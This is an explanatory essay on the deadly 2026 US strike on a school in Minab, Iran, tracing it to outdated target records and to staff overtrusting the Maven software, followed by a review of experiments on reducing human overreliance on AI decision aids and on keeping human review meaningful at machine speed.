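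In the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab was neither unknown nor moving, and it had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time. This makes the expectation less justified but also easier to understand, because staff who had seen Maven pick out a moving launcher may have assumed that it was examining fixed buildings just as closely.

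### The warnings that did appear

CNN's sources gave a different account in July, saying that the Pentagon's databases did contain warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, including data on the Guard facility beside the school. A Bulgarian summary of the CNN report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding such targets to the strike list.

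If this is right, at least some of the people involved had a warning and gave it too little weight. The two accounts can both be true. The officers who approved the old records may have seen the warnings in the databases, while staff later in the process saw only a list in Maven and were reassured by the lack of a flag there. But the published accounts don't establish this, or that the people who expected too much of Maven handled the Minab target.

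The number of separate witnesses is also unclear. Bloomberg and CNN both describe an analyst's observation that never reached the main database, which makes that part of the story more credible. But both outlets relied on anonymous sources, who may include some of the same people.

A warning about old data can help commanders decide where to send analysts, even when it is so common that setting it aside seems reasonable. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry the warning, and 30 of those 600 have changed use, compared with only 2 of the other 400. A commander could expect 570 of the warnings to be harmless, but the warned group would still contain 30 of the 32 mistakes. Analysts would need to check that group to find out which buildings had changed.

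Rechecking 600 buildings for 20 minutes each would take 200 hours, or one day's work for 25 analysts. The work in North Korea suggests that a full update takes far longer, because satellites have to collect new images and analysts need other intelligence. Checking that a building isn't a school takes much less work. Albergotti points out that an internet search might have been enough in this case, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

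### The pace of the campaign

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each approval took, because fixed targets go onto lists long before an attack and different people can review them at the same time. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally check such targets again in the last day or two before an attack. If they noticed anything odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab.

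Still, the pace limited how much could be checked. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency".

An air defence crew that waits for more evidence may lose its ship. A building can't attack the way an approaching aircraft can, so the main risk in leaving one doubtful building off the first day's target list was that the enemy might use it, or move people and equipment out of it, before a later strike. That risk could be serious for a command post. For an ordinary building in a naval compound, it was probably small compared with the harm of hitting a school, so the case for waiting was much stronger than it was aboard the Vincennes.

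With limited time, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to Aydogan. This is sensible if the aim is to keep the list accurate, because a missile launcher can move overnight and a building rarely changes use. But a missile aimed at a building that has changed use may hit the people who now work or study there, whereas one aimed at a launcher that has moved may hit empty ground. If the aim is to prevent civilian deaths, analysts should have updated the fixed buildings with the oldest records earlier.

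### What planners thought they were hitting

The explanation so far depends on the target being an old military building with a label nobody had corrected, but other accounts differ. In a Washington Post report carried in March by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether planners had confused the two.

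The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the UN mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. The mission concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

These versions call for different remedies. Updating the database would correct an old label, but it might not stop someone from confusing a school with a nearby depot. A report that a commander is present may be only hours old, and a current label reading "school" would not disprove it, though it might have made planners ask for better evidence before acting. The accounts could also be compatible if planners believed that a commander was inside what they took to be a naval building. On balance, the reporting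 supports the outdated label, which fits the dates of the satellite images well, but only the Pentagon's files can show which record the planners used.

### People, data or software

In the first weeks, many critics blamed AI for the error. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists were at fault, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The New York Times (2026) also reported that officials thought the error probably resulted from ordinary human failure in wartime. It said that Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

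The former officials' account of where the error began is well supported. The school had separated from the base by 2016 and the analyst wrote the note in 2019, before Maven became central to American operations. Their claim that AI would have caught the change is a guess. Software that compares images could have detected the new wall, but somebody would have had to run it on this building and then connect the result to the target record. A surveillance tool and an analyst had apparently both detected the change already, but the list stayed the same.

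Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and added that personnel often come to understand tools such as Maven in ways that differ from the contract.

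Maven may therefore have worked as intended and still have contributed to the mistake, because staff may have checked less, believing the software was checking for them. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned in the same Semafor report that people could come to rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short their own review. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, so staff now have more reason to expect such a check.

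### Thousands of items in support

Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to US Central Command, has described asking an AI for evidence to support a suspicion and receiving thousands of supporting items. Such a large number sounds persuasive and can mislead people, because it depends largely on how much material the system searched and how loosely it defined support.

Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse is a weapons store, and the system searches 10 million messages, images and reports. If one item in 2,000 seems to fit the suspicion by chance, the search will return 5,000 items even for an ordinary warehouse. A real weapons store might produce 5,500. An analyst who receives 5,500 items and has never run the same search on an ordinary warehouse cannot tell which kind of warehouse this is. Finding thousands of items has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the search returns thousands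 either way.

The items may also repeat one another. One agent's report can appear in a daily summary, a translation, a briefing and several later assessments that cite the briefing. If all 5,000 items come from three original reports, the analyst has at most three independent pieces of evidence. The system may present the items as a long list from many documents, which makes their shared origin hard to see.

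An analyst who asks only for supporting evidence also gets a one-sided selection. A request for evidence that the warehouse is an ordinary business might return 6,000 items from the same archive. Neither total would be strong evidence, but an analyst who saw both would not mistake the first for proof.

Counting pieces of evidence is even less useful when the evidence is old. If a planner had asked for evidence that the Minab building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, a thorough search could have returned a thousand accurate maps, images and reports from before 2016. But those documents would exist whether or not the building later became a school, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether it had changed, and multiplying a thousand of those ratios still gives 1. A single 2018 picture of a playground with a football pitch would have been far stronger evidence of the change than all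 the older documents together.

### The unreleased investigation

An official told the Associated Press, in a July report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Within a week, according to Cohen, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

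Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. But an American official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the delay since then was because failures that went back years had to be examined.

In March a White House spokesperson said that the Department of Defense would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Senate Armed Services Committee later backed a measure that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months, but it was still not public. Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, though he accepted that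 old intelligence might have been the cause.

The secrecy may also have affected later strikes. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Staff still preparing targets in Iran therefore may not have learned which warnings their colleagues had set aside, or that some of them had relied on Maven for a check it might not have been performing.

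## Tests of ways to improve the weighting

Palantir's new tools are one attempt to stop staff from relying on old intelligence. Researchers have tested other remedies, including confidence displays, explanations, and procedures that make people think before they see the AI's advice. Most of these tests used civilians doing everyday tasks, so the effects may be larger or smaller in an operations room.

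A good remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong. Some remedies only make people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. That still raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but people then miss more of the errors that a human reviewer is there to catch.

### Showing the system's confidence

An operator who knows that a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether to believe its label for the aircraft on the screen. A confidence display gives a figure for each case and updates it as conditions change.

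*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a decision aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which would be valuable whenever the situation keeps changing.

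In a related experiment with 27 pilots, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared displays that described the icing with displays that told the pilot what to do. Both kinds helped when their information was accurate, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands. A confidence figure is therefore probably most useful beside a recommended action.

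Designers of tactical maps also have to decide where to show the AI's probabilities. In *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025), a small group of users saw AI-generated target identities on a simulated battle map. One design always showed the probability of each identity in a label, and another showed it only when the user moved the pointer over a dot. Users understood the situation best with the permanent labels, partly because they could not miss the probabilities. But the simulation paused while researchers checked what users had understood, so the test provides little evidence about whether dozens of labels would get in the way during a real attack.

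A displayed reliability figure helps only if it matches how often the system is right under current conditions. In the earlier example, a "hostile" label that was 90 per cent reliable raised the chance that the aircraft was hostile from 20 to 69 per cent. If the enemy changes its tactics and the classifier becomes only 60 per cent reliable, the same label raises the chance to only 27 per cent. But if the display still shows 90 per cent, an operator who uses it as its designers intended will estimate 69 per cent.

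*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, examines headsets that could show a soldier a threat label with an estimate of its uncertainty. The paper notes that current classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that their training data didn't capture. A classifier that has never seen a particular vehicle may confidently label it as one it knows.

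A unit can check the display's reliability figures by comparing them with how often the labels turned out to be correct. If 50 labels shown as 90 per cent reliable include 15 errors instead of the expected 5, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But someone has to establish what all 50 objects were, which may take weeks in a war, and conditions can change again in that time.

*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites evidence that a prompt can help when someone seems to be relying on an AI system too much or too little. The software can prompt people correctly only if it has an accurate estimate of its own reliability, so prompts have the same weakness as the confidence display.

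### Making people think before they see the advice

People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own view. A judgment-first procedure makes them commit to an answer before they see the advice. It is a type of cognitive forcing, a set of methods that interrupt quick acceptance of advice and try to make people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

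| Measure | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| How complex people found the system (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With the forcing methods, people followed wrong AI advice 16 percentage points less often. People with no AI still did much better on the meals where the advice was wrong, so the methods removed only part of the harm.

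Forcing methods also failed to improve accuracy overall, probably because people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient in about 72 per cent of meals if they saw its advice at once, and in about 67 per cent with a forcing method. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent. An armed force might accept that loss when choosing targets, where following wrong advice can kill civilians, but not when planning supply routes.

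The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting or clicking. The more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca's experiment, such people got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but showed no clear improvement in also choosing the best replacement.

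A milder method is to give people only part of the explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). The benefit of withholding information is less clear. *AI Watchdog* describes another result in which partial solutions protected people from wrong answers better than no explanation did, but complete solutions protected them best.

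Delaying the AI's marks can also reduce errors of omission. Marusich and colleagues cite research on visual search, the skill radiologists use to find tumours, in which people missed fewer items when the computer showed its marks only after they had searched the image themselves. Imagery analysts could work the same way, though each image would take longer.

The delay rules out some uses. An air defence operator with 15 seconds can't wait 30 for advice, and typing in a first answer might use up a third of the available time. An analyst with 20 minutes to assess a building can spare one to write down what it looks like before opening the database entry. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can also increase mental load and make people perform worse. People may still abandon their first answer once they see the advice,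 as Holbrook's experiment with the robot showed.

### Training with failures

Training can show people the system's mistakes before they encounter them in real work. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more than people who hadn't. Such training adds no time to the decision beyond the extra checking it is meant to produce.

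It is much less clear how long the effect lasts. Most experiments with imperfect aids take an hour or two, so they can't show whether an operator who sees failures still checks the system months later. The model that best described Strickland's students suggests that the effect may fade quickly. At a learning rate of 0.03, the effect of one failure on the slow estimate has almost disappeared after 100 correct answers, which an operator who handles 50 tracks per shift would reach in two shifts. Habits of checking may last longer than the beliefs the model describes, but a single demonstration during initial training seems unlikely to be enough.

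Repeating the failures in training could help if they occur about as often as they do in the real system. A trainee who sees 10 errors in 50 cases learns what errors look like but may also conclude that the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Hutchinson's students kept underrating an aid after it had recovered, so training that shows too many failures could lead operators to reject good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the real error rate and explaining why the exercise contains so many errors.

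It also matters which failures the training includes. An operator who has practised spotting false "hostile" labels may not notice a missing alert. That practice also wouldn't have helped the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records. They needed to see the software leave an old record unflagged to learn that it doesn't check for outdated records.

### Explanations

An explanation should let a person see when the AI has reasoned badly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, using a task where the AI bases one recommendation on several kinds of information. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Everyone saw each car's photographs, technical details and price, along with the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw two separate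 AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

The AI, GPT-5.1, was right about 75 per cent of the cars that the researchers selected.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

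The fuller display improved accuracy by about five percentage points because people overruled the AI less, even though they also caught fewer of its mistakes. But people would have scored 75 per cent by following the AI every time. Explanations alone made people follow more right advice and had no clear effect on how much wrong advice they rejected. The separate verdicts made people follow more advice, both right and wrong.

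Per 100 cars, people with the fuller display rejected right advice about seven fewer times and accepted wrong advice two more times. The fuller display is an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad, but it does harm if accepting wrong advice is more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice.

Two other recent studies suggest that explanations are a weak safeguard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people checked factual claims with an AI. They rated its explanations as helpful, but the explanations did not change how often they followed wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer in about half of the cases where it was right and about a third of the cases where it was wrong. Written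 explanations and bar charts led people with no experience of AI to accept right advice about three-quarters of the time, but did little for those with experience.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. An explanation such as "The speed and heading fit an attack profile" gives an operator little to check, because the speed and heading of many airliners would fit too. An operator could compare "The aircraft has dropped 2,000 feet in the last minute" with the altitude reading in a second or two, and that comparison might have exposed the mistake on the Vincennes.

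People also need a reason to check the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same fact-checking experiment, links consulting the evidence with low trust in the AI. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A display that makes a system seem more trustworthy could therefore discourage the checking that explanations are supposed to support. Steyvers's experiments showed that the wording and length of an answer can have a similar effect.

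### Showing where information came from and how old it is

A provenance record lists the sources behind an output. In principle, it lets readers correct two weighting errors by discounting reports that share a source and records that nobody has updated. Without one, analysts can't apply NATO's rule against counting one source twice.

Listing the inputs to an AI's advice may make people weigh it less well. Mishra and colleagues selected cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they rejected only 25 per cent of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent when they saw just the overall verdict. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

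It was reasonable for participants to give weight to the agreement, since nobody had told them it meant nothing and agreement is informative in many real systems. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count. Having the software merge two related reports and display one may therefore work better than labelling them as related.

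Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. This would avoid false reassurance, unless people start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the sources agree. The suggestion also needs testing, since the participants who saw conflicts didn't use them.

A useful grade for an AI output would show what kind of uncertainty the output has. Marusich and colleagues describe a model that can report uncertainty separately by type and source, so a commander could see whether an assessment is weak because an image is blurred or because reports are missing. If the output includes a numerical probability, it should also show which of these uncertainties the probability already accounts for, so that people don't lower their confidence twice for the same blurred image.

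The most useful addition for judging the age of information would be the date when somebody last observed the object, shown beside the date of the database entry. It takes a second to read, but a date or warning doesn't help if commanders set it aside, as CNN's sources said they did in Iran.

Palantir's tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target instead of leaving the reader to notice its age. No independent test of them seems to be public. Such a test should measure how many outdated targets analysts find in the same amount of time with and without the tool. As an invented example, suppose 32 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and a tool flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 123 targets, including 26 of the outdated ones. At 20 minutes per target, analysts would need 41 hours to check the flagged targets, compared with 333 hours for the whole list.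 If they spent 41 hours checking targets chosen at random, they would find about four outdated ones.

That would be a great improvement, even though six outdated targets would remain unflagged. The benefit depends on what the tool can search. If it rereads the record that produced the recommendation, it will find the same label and may falsely confirm it. In Minab, the tool would have needed access to new imagery, the school's website or the separate system that held the analyst's note. A fair test would therefore include errors that can be detected only with information from outside the main database, and would report the tool's false alarms as well as its successes.

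### Reviewing at machine speed

All of these remedies assume that people have time to use them. Critics argue that AI now proposes targets faster than people can review them, which makes human approval a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Hehir (2026) adds in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that errors become harder to catch as linked systems run faster.

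The US government says that people still decide, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But the law offers little guidance on how much a person must do. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in targeting.

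A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that existing reviews were not built for a pace of about one strike every 86 seconds. But staff can check planned targets in advance and in parallel. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take 42 people one eight-hour shift, and three independent checks of each target would take 125 people. That is a lot of trained staff, but far fewer than the 2,000 or more who worked in the American targeting cell in 2003. Whether there is enough time to check planned targets therefore depends largely on how many people the military chooses to employ and when it chooses to start.

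A commander could also slow the rate of strikes to match the number of checks staff can complete. This suits strikes on fixed buildings, but not the interception of incoming missiles. It also means that some enemy forces survive longer and may move or attack. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that matching an adversary's capabilities is a basic requirement, but argues that restraint also has military value because it holds alliances together and sustains public support.

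Another approach is to let software handle routine checks and reserve certain judgments for people. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's example, a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful but would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks, and sensor data cannot establish how much those talks are worth.

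If only 50 of the 1,000 targets raised such questions, one person could review them all in about 17 hours, at 20 minutes each. But a person or software has to pick out those 50. A rule that sent every target near a school to a human reviewer would have missed the building in Minab if it relied on a database that listed the school as a military facility. The information used to select targets for human review therefore needs a separate check, and people may also need to review a random sample of the targets that the software classifies as routine.

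When a decision must be made in seconds, forces can automate it within narrow limits that people set in advance. Some air defences already complete engagements this way. People can then weigh the evidence before an attack, when they have time to examine it and decide which mistakes would be worse. The limits have to be narrow in practice, unlike the Patriot criteria, which were broad enough for a British Tornado to meet them. Someone also has to withdraw permission for automatic engagement when the conditions the limits were based on change, for example when friendly aircraft start using the same airspace.

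The War on the Rocks article also proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps challenging targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could work as fast as the system it challenges, but the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The red team would also need different information from that system. Suppose a list contains 50 wrong targets and the red team catches 80 per cent of the errors that its information could reveal. If its information could reveal all 50, 10 remain. If 30 of the 50 come from outdated records that the red team also relies on, it catches 16 of the other 20 and 34 remain.
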